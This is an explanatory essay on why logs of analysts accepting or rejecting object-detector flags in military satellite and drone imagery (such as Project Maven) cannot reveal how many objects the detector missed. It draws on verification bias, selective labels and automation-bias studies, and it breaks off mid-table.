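# Missed Objects When Analysts Review Only What a Detector Flags in Imagery

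## How detectors flag objects and analysts review them

Military and intelligence analysts use computer-vision software to find vehicles, aircraft, launchers and other objects in satellite images and drone video. The core of this software is a detector, a model trained on labelled examples to mark objects of chosen classes in new images and give each mark a confidence score. An analyst then confirms or rejects the marks that score high enough. If the detector fails to mark an object, the analyst isn't asked to review it, and the analyst's decisions include no record of it unless somebody happens to notice it. This makes missed objects much harder to count than false alarms.

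The best-known American programme of this kind is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved in April 2017. Its ostensible purpose was to sort through thousands of hours of drone footage. But in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) reports that its first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers intended from the start to use it for targeting too. Maven began training models on satellite photos in 2020, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines the detectors' output with other data and is used to take a proposed target through approval to attack.

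The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US intelligence agency for imagery and maps, later took over much of Maven. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's AI office to assume oversight from NGA (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026, from a Reuters story). A Pentagon official said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the covered commands (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Most of these users may never judge a detector's output, because the platform also holds troop records, logistics and supply data.

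### From image to queue

Suppose a satellite photographs a strip of ground 10 kilometres wide and 25 kilometres long, at half a metre per pixel. (The figures in this example are invented.) The image measures 20,000 by 50,000 pixels, or one billion pixels, and a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers an area of 14 by 7 pixels.

Detectors usually work on much smaller images, and shrinking the strip to fit would leave the tank smaller than a single pixel. So the software first cuts the strip into tiles, here 1,575 of them, each 1,000 pixels square. Neighbouring tiles overlap by 200 pixels, so a tank cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next.

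The detector processes each tile separately and returns a list of candidate boxes, each with a class ("tank", "truck") and a score between 0 and 1. Many of the candidates are shadows, sheds and rocks with scores near zero. The software then places the boxes on the full image and merges those that overlap heavily, since a tank in the overlap between tiles may have several boxes. Finally, it applies a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a box with a score of 0.51 is flagged and added to the analyst's queue, while a box with a score of 0.49 is dropped. Scores are useful for ranking boxes, but there is no guarantee that half of the boxes at 0.5 contain tanks unless someone has checked the scores against ground truth for this kind of imagery.

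A tank can be missed at several points in this process. The detector may not put a box on it, may give the box a score too low to be flagged, such as 0.3, or may label the tank a truck. The merging step may combine two tanks parked side by side into one flag. In the first two cases, the queue contains nothing for that spot, so the analyst can't tell it from bare ground.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

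A flag on a real object of the stated class is a true positive. A flag where no such object exists is a false positive, or false alarm. A false negative, or miss, is an object of a wanted class that is visible in the imagery but not flagged by the detector. A tank hidden inside a closed shed does not count as a miss. True negatives are places with neither an object nor a flag. A tank labelled as a truck counts twice, as a false alarm for trucks and a miss for tanks.

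Deciding whether a box sits "on" an object also requires a rule. A standard one divides the area that the detector's box shares with the true outline box by the area that the two cover together, and counts a result of 0.5 or more as a hit. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to everyday photographs. The rule is severe on small objects. If a perfect 14-by-7 box is shifted five pixels along the tank, the ratio drops to 0.47 and the flag fails the laboratory test, although any analyst would still know which tank to look at.

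Three ratios follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of flags that are real objects: true positives divided by all flags.
- Recall is the share of real, visible objects that the detector flagged: true positives divided by true positives plus misses.
- Prevalence is the share of image tiles, or of places, that contain a wanted object.

Suppose the strip is divided into 1,000 squares, each 500 metres on a side, and that 50 of them hold one tank each and the rest hold none, so prevalence is 5%. The table gives invented but plausible results for one detector at three thresholds, with at most one flag per square.

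| Threshold | Flags | True positives | False alarms | Misses | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 948 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 930 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 180 | 45 | 135 | 5 | 815 | 25% | 90% |

Every row uses the same detector with a different cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5 finds ten more tanks and adds 18 false alarms. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds five more tanks and adds 115 false alarms. Five tanks are still missed because the detector gave them a very low score or no box.

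The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which differs between counting trucks for a monthly estimate and looking for a missile launcher near one's own troops. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a miss gives the analyst nothing to review, so complaints from users will tend to push the threshold up, which increases misses.

Overall accuracy, the share of squares that the detector got right, is a poor guide when objects are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's accuracy is 97%, but software that never flagged anything would reach 95% on the same strip.

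Precision also depends on prevalence. Suppose the same detector, still at a threshold of 0.5, is used on a strip with only five tanks in its 1,000 squares. If it behaves as before, it will flag four of the tanks and raise about 21 false alarms, so precision falls from 67% to 16% while recall stays at 80%. An analyst on the second strip would think the detector was far worse, though it is just as able to find a tank.

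### Why review replaced search

Drone video had piled up faster than anyone could watch it. Much of it sat unused, according to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, an article on Military.com. The article also recounts how Air Force Lieutenant General John Shanahan explained in May 2017 that Maven's algorithms were meant to find and label "the juicy parts" of the video, which teams of three analysts were doing by hand at the time. Automating this first pass could in theory let analysts spend more time confirming highlighted findings and less time discovering things themselves.

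NGA has the same difficulty with still images of the whole planet. In July 2026 the agency asked companies for tools that detect changes on the ground worldwide and report each with a location and a confidence score. It did so because existing commercial tools typically need an analyst to pick out an area of interest before comparing images, which is labour-intensive, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*.

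Judging a flag is also quick. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed five annotators photographs with one box drawn on each and had them press a key for yes or no. An answer took 1.6 seconds on average. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which drawing a box by hand took 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control. The ratio does not carry over to military imagery, because drawing a box around a dog in an everyday photograph is a different job from searching a desert for a tank. But in both settings, the yes-or-no question is quick partly because it requires no search. The annotators never had to say whether they could see further objects in the picture, which the paper gives as a reason the task stayed simple.

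Even there, answering quickly led to errors. About 15% of the yes answers and 8.5% of the no answers were wrong, and nearly half of all errors involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture. A tank in a tile 1,000 pixels wide fills about one ten-thousandth of it, which is a good reason to enlarge the flagged area before anyone judges it.

On the invented strip, reviewing 60 flags at 1.6 seconds each takes about a minute and a half. Searching all 1,000 squares at ten seconds each, which is hasty, takes nearly three hours. Real analysts spend longer on both, but the gap would have to shrink enormously before a full search seemed practical to a busy unit. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, runs its targeting cell with roughly 20 people and matched the performance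 of an Iraq war cell that drew on more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### What the analyst sees

An analyst's chance of noticing a tank that the detector missed depends on what the software displays and what the analyst is asked to do. At one extreme, the analyst sees only a queue of small image crops, each centred on a box drawn by the detector, with buttons to accept or reject. A tank 300 metres from the nearest flag does not appear on the screen. This arrangement is the fastest, but the analyst can discover a missed object only if it happens to be inside another flag's crop.

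Software can also show the whole frame with boxes drawn around the flagged objects. An attentive analyst might then spot an unflagged tank, although the boxes may affect where people look. If the software shows only frames with at least one flag, the analyst won't see a frame in which the detector missed everything.

Both arrangements are accept-or-reject review as long as the analyst's assigned task is only to judge the flags, not to search the rest of the imagery.

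The remaining option is a reference search, in which an analyst searches the imagery without seeing the detector's output and lists the objects they find. Comparing this list with the detector's afterward can reveal objects that either one missed. But a reference search takes the hours that the detector was supposed to save.

Public accounts of Maven mostly describe analysts accepting or rejecting detections, though some suggest that analysts also saw the whole frame. Kraus writes that in the early years users typically saw the detections inside the program they already used to watch drone footage, which implies boxes or dots on the full picture. People were also watching the footage for themselves. During one live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

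The most detailed public account involving satellite images is of a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, an Army base in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* describes soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps studying the images in their command post, moments after an AI program had scanned the same images for targets. The program prompted the soldiers to confirm its selection, a decommissioned tank. They confirmed it, the system sent a firing instruction to a rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. The soldiers' decision was a yes or no on one flag. Since they were studying the images too, they might have noticed any second tank that the program had missed, but it is unclear from the account whether they had orders to look for one,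 or whether they had searched before the program displayed its choice.

Later accounts describe a review process closer to pure confirmation. In Manson's book, an officer rapidly agrees with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer, an artillery targeter, had little insight into why the machine had flagged what it did, according to GZERO Media's (2026) interview with Manson. At NGA, the detector also influences which images analysts open. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that an analyst begins by running computer vision on an image, and that it helps to show "which images to look at" (quoted in MeriTalk, *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). Probasco likewise writes that the Maven Smart System automatically highlights images for intelligence analysts to review.

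Public sources describe the interface only briefly. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* mentions yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines for friendly forces and no-strike zones, but does not make clear whether analysts see them on a full image, a crop or a map. Probasco, whose team watched the system in use in 2023, reprints one Army screenshot and considers it inappropriate to publish the system's details. None of these accounts states the threshold for a flag, who sets it, or whether analysts ever open imagery in which the detector flagged nothing.

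## What accept-or-reject decisions show and what they cannot show

After a month of accept-or-reject review, a unit has a log with one row for each flag, giving its location, the class and score the detector assigned, and the analyst's verdict. The log takes no extra work to produce and may hold thousands of expert decisions. It is good evidence about the detector's false alarms, but however long it gets, it holds no information about how many objects the detector missed.

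### Why the log cannot give recall

Call the number of accepted flags A and the number of misses M. Assume for the moment that analysts judge every flag, never make a mistake, and never meet the same object under two flags. Then A is the number of real objects that the detector flagged, and

recall = A / (A + M)

The log gives A. The argument that it cannot give M runs as follows:

1. The log gains a row only when the detector raises a flag.
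2. A missed object has no flag, by definition, so it adds no row.
3. A missed object does not alter any other row, because it has no bearing on whether a flag two kilometres away marks a real tank.
4. The log would therefore be the same whether M was zero or ten thousand.

Recall changes with M but the log does not, so recall cannot be calculated from the log alone. Statisticians would say that recall is not *identified*, meaning that different values of recall fit the log equally well.

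The most doubtful premise in practice is that only flags add rows to the log. An analyst who sees the whole frame might notice an unflagged tank and enter it by hand. Ten such entries would mean that the detector missed at least ten tanks, but M can't be calculated from them because the log doesn't record how much unflagged imagery the analyst searched, or how carefully.

In an invented example, a detector raised 1,000 flags and analysts accepted 800 of them. The table shows two situations that would each produce these counts.

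| | 100 objects missed | 2,400 objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the log | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 800 | 800 |
| Rejected | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Real, visible objects | 900 | 3,200 |
| Recall | 89% | 25% |

A commander can't tell from the log of accept-or-reject decisions whether the detector finds nine tanks in ten or one in four. Reviewing more flags narrows the margin of error on precision, from about 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 flags to a quarter of a point with 100,000, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about recall.

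Researchers in several fields have run into this gap. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014), a paper on judging pedestrian detectors without labelled test images, notes that every quantity needed to calculate recall is known except the number of missed detections. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem for online platforms that use software to find prohibited posts. Reviewing a random sample of the posts the software flagged is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires reviewing posts it did not flag.

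A model can be highly precise and still miss most of the items it should flag. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings, and most of its apparent false alarms were remote jobs that the employer had entered incorrectly. The usual check, reading a sample of the postings marked remote, would have shown the high precision but not the missed jobs. Farahat could measure the misses because the audit also sampled postings that the model had not marked.

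The remote jobs that the model missed also paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. This was because the model caught short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tended to advertise better-paid jobs. Satellite images are very different from job advertisements, but a detector could easily have the same fault. If it finds tanks parked in the open and misses tanks under netting, the accepted flags will misrepresent how many tanks there are, where they are and what they are doing.

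### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. To learn whether a screening test was right, they need a more reliable reference test, such as a biopsy. Doctors are reluctant to biopsy someone who tested negative, so most patients with a known diagnosis tested positive. Calculating the screening test's accuracy from these patients alone produces an error called verification bias.

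Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) describes a hypothetical study in which 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The test for it has a true sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 80%. Doctors check everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positive | 80, all checked | 90, all checked |
| Tested negative | 20, of whom 2 checked | 810, of whom 81 checked |

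Among the patients whom doctors checked, 82 were ill, and the test had caught 80 of them. That makes sensitivity look like 98% instead of 80%, because doctors never examined 18 of the 20 ill patients the test missed. Specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, looks too low, at 47% instead of 90%. Precision is correct at 47%, because it concerns only people who tested positive, and doctors checked all of them.

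In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the rate of illness among the checked negatives to all the negatives. Here 2 of the 83 checked negatives were ill, or 2.4%, which implies 20 ill people among all 830 negatives. Adding the 80 whom the test caught gives 100 ill patients and a sensitivity of 80%, which is the true figure.

In symbols, let n₁ be the number of people who tested positive. Among those of them whom doctors checked, s₁ were ill and r₁ were healthy. Let n₀, s₀ and r₀ be the same counts for people who tested negative. The estimate is then

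recall = [n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁)] / [n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀ × s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

The top line estimates how many ill people the test caught. The last term in the bottom line estimates how many it missed.

The correction can change the result greatly. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Doctors then examined the coronary arteries of 62.5% of the patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan's sensitivity was 74.1% when calculated from the examined patients alone and 24.0% after the correction.

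That second figure depends heavily on 28 people, the only ones doctors examined out of the 407 with a negative scan. Fifteen of them had diseased arteries. The formula assumes that disease was equally common among the other 379. If doctors picked the 28 because they looked unwell, disease was probably rarer among the rest, which would mean the scan was better than 24.0% suggests. Unflagged tanks that an analyst finds by chance would raise the same problem, because people tend to look where they already expect to find something.

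In accept-or-reject review, analysts check only the places the detector flags. Here n₁ is the number of flags, of which s₁ are accepted and r₁ rejected, and n₀ is the number of places without a flag. Nobody checks those unflagged places, so s₀ and r₀ are both zero, and the fraction s₀/(s₀ + r₀) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Setting it to zero assumes that the detector missed nothing, and the formula then gives every detector a recall of 100%. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this situation extreme verification bias and states that the usual accuracy rates cannot be estimated in it.

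Researchers can still calculate the full range of values that the data allow. Alonzo describes a method by Andrzej Kosinski and Huiman Barnhart that considers every possible diagnosis for the unchecked patients. In the chest-pain study, sensitivity could be as low as 10% if all 379 unchecked patients who tested negative were ill and all 30 unchecked patients who tested positive were healthy. It could be as high as 83% if the reverse were true.

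For imagery, the range of possible recall is usually too wide to be useful. On the invented strip of 1,000 squares, with at most one tank in each, a threshold of 0.5 gave 40 correct flags and left 940 squares unflagged. Recall was 100% if all 940 were empty and 4% if each held a tank. A total of 940 missed tanks would be implausible, but only because of what is known about the enemy's army, which is not in the log. If other intelligence showed that the strip held at most 60 tanks, recall would be at least 67%.

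### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels problem" for a related difficulty in computer science. Its main example is bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. An algorithm that predicts who will fail to return can therefore be tested only on defendants whom judges released.

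D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his consulting work for a company that made small loans. If loan officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could use repayment records to see who was right, but it had no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. Evaluators can then only put upper and lower bounds on the algorithm's performance, and the gap between the bounds grows with the share of applicants in this unresolved group. In a search for tanks, the unresolved group is all the unflagged imagery, which is nearly everything the satellite photographed.

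In some ways a detector is easier to study than a judge. Judges may act on unrecorded information, such as how a defendant behaved in court, so the people they release can differ from the people they jail in ways that researchers can't adjust for. A detector flags objects according to a score and a threshold, and the software can save both. Someone could also go back to the archived image and check whether an unflagged square contains an object, whereas no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court or fled.

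The standard statistical remedies for missing outcomes fail here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that they assume every case had some chance, however small, of having its outcome recorded. A recorded case that had a one-in-ten chance can then count ten times, to represent itself and nine similar cases without a record. The assumption fails in New Hampshire, for example, where a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail and so have no chance of a recorded outcome after release. It also fails for every unflagged square in accept-or-reject review, because the chance of review is zero and no weight can make up for cases that never appear. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are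 missing at random, given the recorded data, and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases many people, and their known outcomes can be used to test how a stricter algorithm would have done. The nearest equivalent in imagery is a unit that uses a low threshold and so reviews flags that other units never see. This helps to compare thresholds, but even the most lenient unit doesn't review places where the detector placed no box.

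De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest another approach: treating experts' decisions as the truth in cases where experts nearly always make the same decision. They tried this with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly decided not to investigate, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this.

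That remedy depends on an expert having considered the case. Hotline staff at least took the calls that they set aside. No analyst has looked at an unflagged square, so recording it as empty would mean using the detector's output as the standard for judging the detector. (It would also teach a later model, if someone trained it on these records, to miss the same objects.)

### Missed tanks and rejected tanks

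Analysts make mistakes too, although we have assumed so far that they don't. If an analyst rejects a correct flag, a real tank can be left out of the final report. People sometimes call this a miss as well, but the error is the analyst's rather than the detector's, and it leaves a row in the log that a second analyst can reopen.

Suppose a second team rechecks the 1,000 flags in the invented case. They find that 20 of the 800 accepted flags were not tanks and that 40 of the 200 rejected flags were tanks. The detector therefore flagged 820 real tanks, and its precision was 82%, not the 80% implied by the analysts' decisions. The analysts accepted 780 of those tanks.

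If the detector left 100 tanks unflagged, there were 920 in all, of which it found 89% and 85% reached the report. If it left 2,400 unflagged, there were 3,220, of which it found 25% and 24% reached the report. The second team's work improves the estimate of precision and recovers 40 tanks, which might matter a great deal to the people near them. But the unit still can't tell from that work whether the detector missed 100 tanks or 2,400.

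Analysts' errors can still distort precision substantially. If analysts erred as often as the annotators in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who were looking at everyday photographs, 120 of the 800 acceptances and 17 of the 200 rejections would be wrong. Precision would then be about 70% rather than 80%. A programme has good reason to measure how often two analysts agree on the same flag, but they could agree on every flag even if the detector missed three tanks out of four.

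### What the log can measure

Precision is the most useful measure a unit can calculate from the log. With enough decisions, the unit can calculate it separately for tanks and trucks, for desert and city, or for each range of scores. It can check, for instance, whether about half of the flags scored near 0.5 are real. This works if analysts review every flag or a random selection. If they review only the flags near a known base, the result applies only to flags near that base. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the equivalent point about medicine, that predictive values such as precision remain unbiased when the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result, but not when doctors also consider other information about the patient.

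Review decisions can also compare two detectors. Run both on the same imagery and have analysts judge every flag that either one raises. Suppose they confirm 800 of the objects that Detector A flagged and 600 of those that Detector B flagged. If N is the unknown number of real objects, A's recall is 800/N and B's is 600/N. Dividing one by the other removes N:

(800/N) / (600/N) = 800/600 = 1.33

Detector A finds 800 objects, a third more than the 600 Detector B finds. Their recalls are 80% and 60% if the imagery contains 1,000 objects, and 8% and 6% if it contains 10,000, but the ratio of their recalls is the same in both cases. Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues worked out this method of comparison for medical screening in 1987, and Margaret Pepe and Todd Alonzo extended it in 2001 so that researchers could study how such ratios vary with other factors.

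Besides the ratio, the comparison gives an upper limit on each detector's recall. Suppose both detectors flagged 500 of the confirmed objects. Then together they found 900 different objects, so N is at least 900, and A's recall can't be above 89% or B's above 67%. The log still gives no lower limit on either detector's recall.

The ceilings are more useful when less remains unchecked. In Broemeling's invented example, 82 patients have both a CT scan and an MRI scan for lung cancer, and the 61 with at least one positive result have a biopsy. The biopsies find 35 cancers. CT had detected 26 of them and MRI 23, so CT's sensitivity is 1.13 times MRI's. The other 21 patients had no biopsy, so CT's sensitivity must lie between 46%, if all of them had cancer, and 74%, if none did. That range might be narrow enough for some decisions. But several hundred square kilometres of unchecked ground could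 contain so many missed objects that the worst case would hardly limit the estimate.

Researchers sometimes fill the gap with an assumption. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a study of three screening tests, followed up only women with at least one positive result. It reported absolute accuracy figures by assuming that women who were negative on all three tests had almost no chance of disease. That may well be reasonable for three tests that look for different signs of illness, but two detectors trained on similar images may well overlook the same camouflaged vehicles. The same assumption would give Detectors A and B recalls of 89% and 67%, even if the true figures were 8% and 6%.

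The comparison also requires that both detectors had the same objects to find. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses trials that give each test to a different group of people. The ratio of detected cases is reliable in these trials only if disease is equally common in both groups. The paper describes a cervical screening trial in which some women took their own samples and others had to have a clinician take them. More women withdrew from the clinician group, and those who did may have been at higher risk, which would leave that group with fewer cases to detect.

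A military unit would have this problem whenever it compared one month with the next. If analysts confirmed 400 tanks in May and, after a software update, 300 in June, the update may have made the detector worse, or 100 tanks may have left. To find out, the unit would have to run the old and new versions on the same images and review all the flags from both.

Counting how many of the tanks that analysts have already confirmed are found by the new detector does not measure its recall on all tanks. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows that recall can be estimated directly from a clean sample of known positives, even without any known negatives, but the sample has to represent all the positives. The confirmed tanks are in the log because the old detector flagged them. The old detector would therefore score 100% on this test, and the new one's score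 would be its recall on tanks that the old one could already find.

### Reviewing the low scores

A practical objection is that the detector may well have drawn a box around a missed object but scored it below the threshold. If analysts also reviewed those boxes, they would find the missed tanks and could count them.

Reviewing lower-scoring detections reveals some of the missed tanks. On the invented strip, analysts who reviewed everything above 0.2 would confirm 45 tanks, five more than at 0.5. They could conclude that recall at 0.5 was at most 40 out of 45, or 89%. The true figure was 40 out of 50, or 80%, because the detector missed another five tanks even at 0.2.

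The new review misses those five tanks, as the old one missed the other five, because it shows analysts no box on them. Suppose the strip also held 150 tanks under camouflage netting, and the detector placed no box on any of them. The low-threshold log would be identical, but there would now be 200 tanks and recall at 0.5 would be 20%. Lowering the threshold again, to 0.1 or 0.01, could show analysts more boxes, but even at zero they would see only the places where the detector had put one.

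To extrapolate how many tanks are still missing, a unit has to assume that they are slightly harder versions of those already found. Lowering the threshold in two steps found ten more tanks and then five, which on this assumption would leave perhaps two or three. The assumption may hold for tanks that are partly in shadow, but it is unlikely to hold for a new type of launcher that was not in the training images, or for vehicles that an enemy has worked to hide.

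Lowering the threshold also gives analysts many more false alarms to review. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* suggests expressing the trade-off between two tests as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive, which a unit can calculate without knowing recall. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 23 false alarms for each additional tank detected on the original strip, and about 240 on the strip with only five tanks.

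Lowering the detector's threshold occasionally is worthwhile because it can reveal poor recall. If doing so doubles the number of confirmed tanks, recall at the old threshold was at most 50%. If it adds almost none, the detector may have already found nearly every tank, or it may be unable to recognise the rest at any threshold. To find out which, someone has to review a sample of the imagery that the detector did not flag. The sample can be small relative to the archive, as long as it is random. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, estimates recall by sampling both the documents a search returned and those it did not.

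### What an area without flags tells an analyst

The unknown recall matters most when someone treats the lack of a flag as evidence that no object is present. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new information, gives the strength of that evidence.

Suppose that, before seeing any imagery, an analyst estimates that each of 1,000 areas has a 10% chance of containing one visible missile launcher. The table compares two detectors that each flag 2% of empty areas, one with 90% recall and the other with 30%.

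| | Recall 90% | Recall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with a launcher | 100 | 100 |
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 70 |
| Empty areas without a flag | 882 | 882 |
| All areas without a flag | 892 | 952 |
| Chance that an unflagged area has a launcher | 1.1% | 7.4% |

In general, if p is the probability before the detector runs, r is recall and f is the share of empty areas with a false alarm, the probability that an unflagged area has a launcher is

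p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If an area has a 10% probability of containing an object, the lack of a flag lowers that to about 1% when the detector's recall is 90%, but only to about 7% when its recall is 30%. Both areas look the same on the screen, although an analyst who would send a convoy through an area with a 1% risk might want another look at one with a 7% risk.

An analyst who was certain that 10% of areas had launchers could calculate recall from the log. There would be 100 launchers, and analysts confirmed 30, so recall would be 30%. But the 10% is usually a judgement, and a different judgement fits the log just as well. If only 33 areas had launchers and the detector's recall was 90%, analysts would again confirm 30 launchers, and they would reject 19 false alarms instead of 18. Only three launchers would remain unflagged, not 70, and the chance of one in any unflagged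 area would be about 0.35%.

Photographing the area again may not help either. If the detector had an independent 30% chance of finding the launcher each time, a second image without a flag would lower the probability that a launcher is present from 7.4% to 5.4%. But if the detector missed the launcher because of netting, and the netting is still there, it will probably miss it again, and more images would add very little.

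Estimates of the size of an enemy force have the same weakness. In the invented case with 800 accepted flags, the enemy has 900 tanks if the detector missed 100 and 3,200 if it missed 2,400. If the analysts' decisions are right, 800 is a minimum. Estimating the total requires dividing that count by the detector's recall, which the log does not contain. Changes in the count are also ambiguous. If it falls from 800 to 600, a quarter of the tanks may have withdrawn, or 1,000 tanks may have stayed where they were while better camouflage reduced recall from 80% to 60%. A planner who sees only the count could mistake better camouflage for a withdrawal.

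The risk to civilians can be worse, because a missed person may be killed by a strike that would not have gone ahead if they had been seen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilians are visible in the open near a proposed target, and that the detector raises a false alarm in 2% of areas without any. If it flags 90% of areas with civilians, an image with no flag lowers the chance that they are there to 4%. If it flags only 30% of those areas, the chance is still 23%. An officer could correctly read both images as "no civilians detected", but assuming that no civilians were there would be wrong almost one time in four in the second case.

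Even this calculation covers only people the camera could see, so it leaves out a family inside the building. If the detector's classes include vehicles and launchers but not people, an image without flags is no evidence about whether anyone is standing next to the target.

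## Whether analysts catch unflagged objects when they see the whole image

Even when the software displays the whole frame, analysts may overlook objects that the detector missed. Researchers have tested this in medicine and in simulated military scenes, and found that people using a detection aid often overlook objects the aid left unmarked, including objects they could have found without it.

The most recent of these experiments comes from breast screening, where readers always have the whole image. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later the readers judged the same cases with commercial AI software that marked suspicious regions. Forty of the cases were cancers, including 14 chosen because the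 software had failed to mark them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (between five and six) with it.

On the cancers that the software missed, readers also made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) with the software, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. Taib's team attributes the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort" when the software failed to highlight the right area, as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But fixations fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless. Fixations also became slightly shorter. The team's conference abstract reports this for the software's false alarms, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*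 reports it for the missed cancers.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the software may have changed between rounds. Readers also called back fewer healthy women on whom the software had raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of these cases with the software and 21% without it. If readers had become more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, both results would have moved in the direction they did. Having half the readers start with the software would have helped separate this effect from the software's. The study also tested only one company's product, and its readers had little experience working with AI.

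### Relying on the absence of a flag

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as accepting a detector's flag on a shed. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as passing over a tank that has no box around it.

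Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, drew a related distinction in 2001 between compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. An analyst who stops to examine every flag is complying with the detector, while one who skims the rest of the frame because it has no boxes is relying on it. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens later applied the distinction to people controlling simulated drones. They linked false alarms mainly to changes in compliance and failures to alert mainly to changes in reliance.

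Imagery analysts get much better feedback on their compliance (acting on a detector's flags) than on their reliance (assuming that unflagged areas are empty). An analyst who trusts flags too much can learn from repeated false alarms, but one who relies on a poor detector can go for months without any sign that it is missing objects. *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue imagery, likewise concludes that human oversight works when errors are visible.

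An analyst short of time is right to leave unflagged areas until last if the detector's recall is high, but the analyst usually doesn't know its recall. *MDEF-AI*, a theoretical paper on medical decision aids, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating a lack of alerts as evidence of safety without considering how often the system misses things.

### Cancers that an older aid left unmarked

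Two decades before Taib's experiment, a study with much older software had a similar result. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the marks from a commercial aid. They chose cases on which the aid did badly. It marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on nine. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the aid. The table shows how often each group correctly called the patient back.

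| What the aid did on the cancer case | Readers with the aid | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
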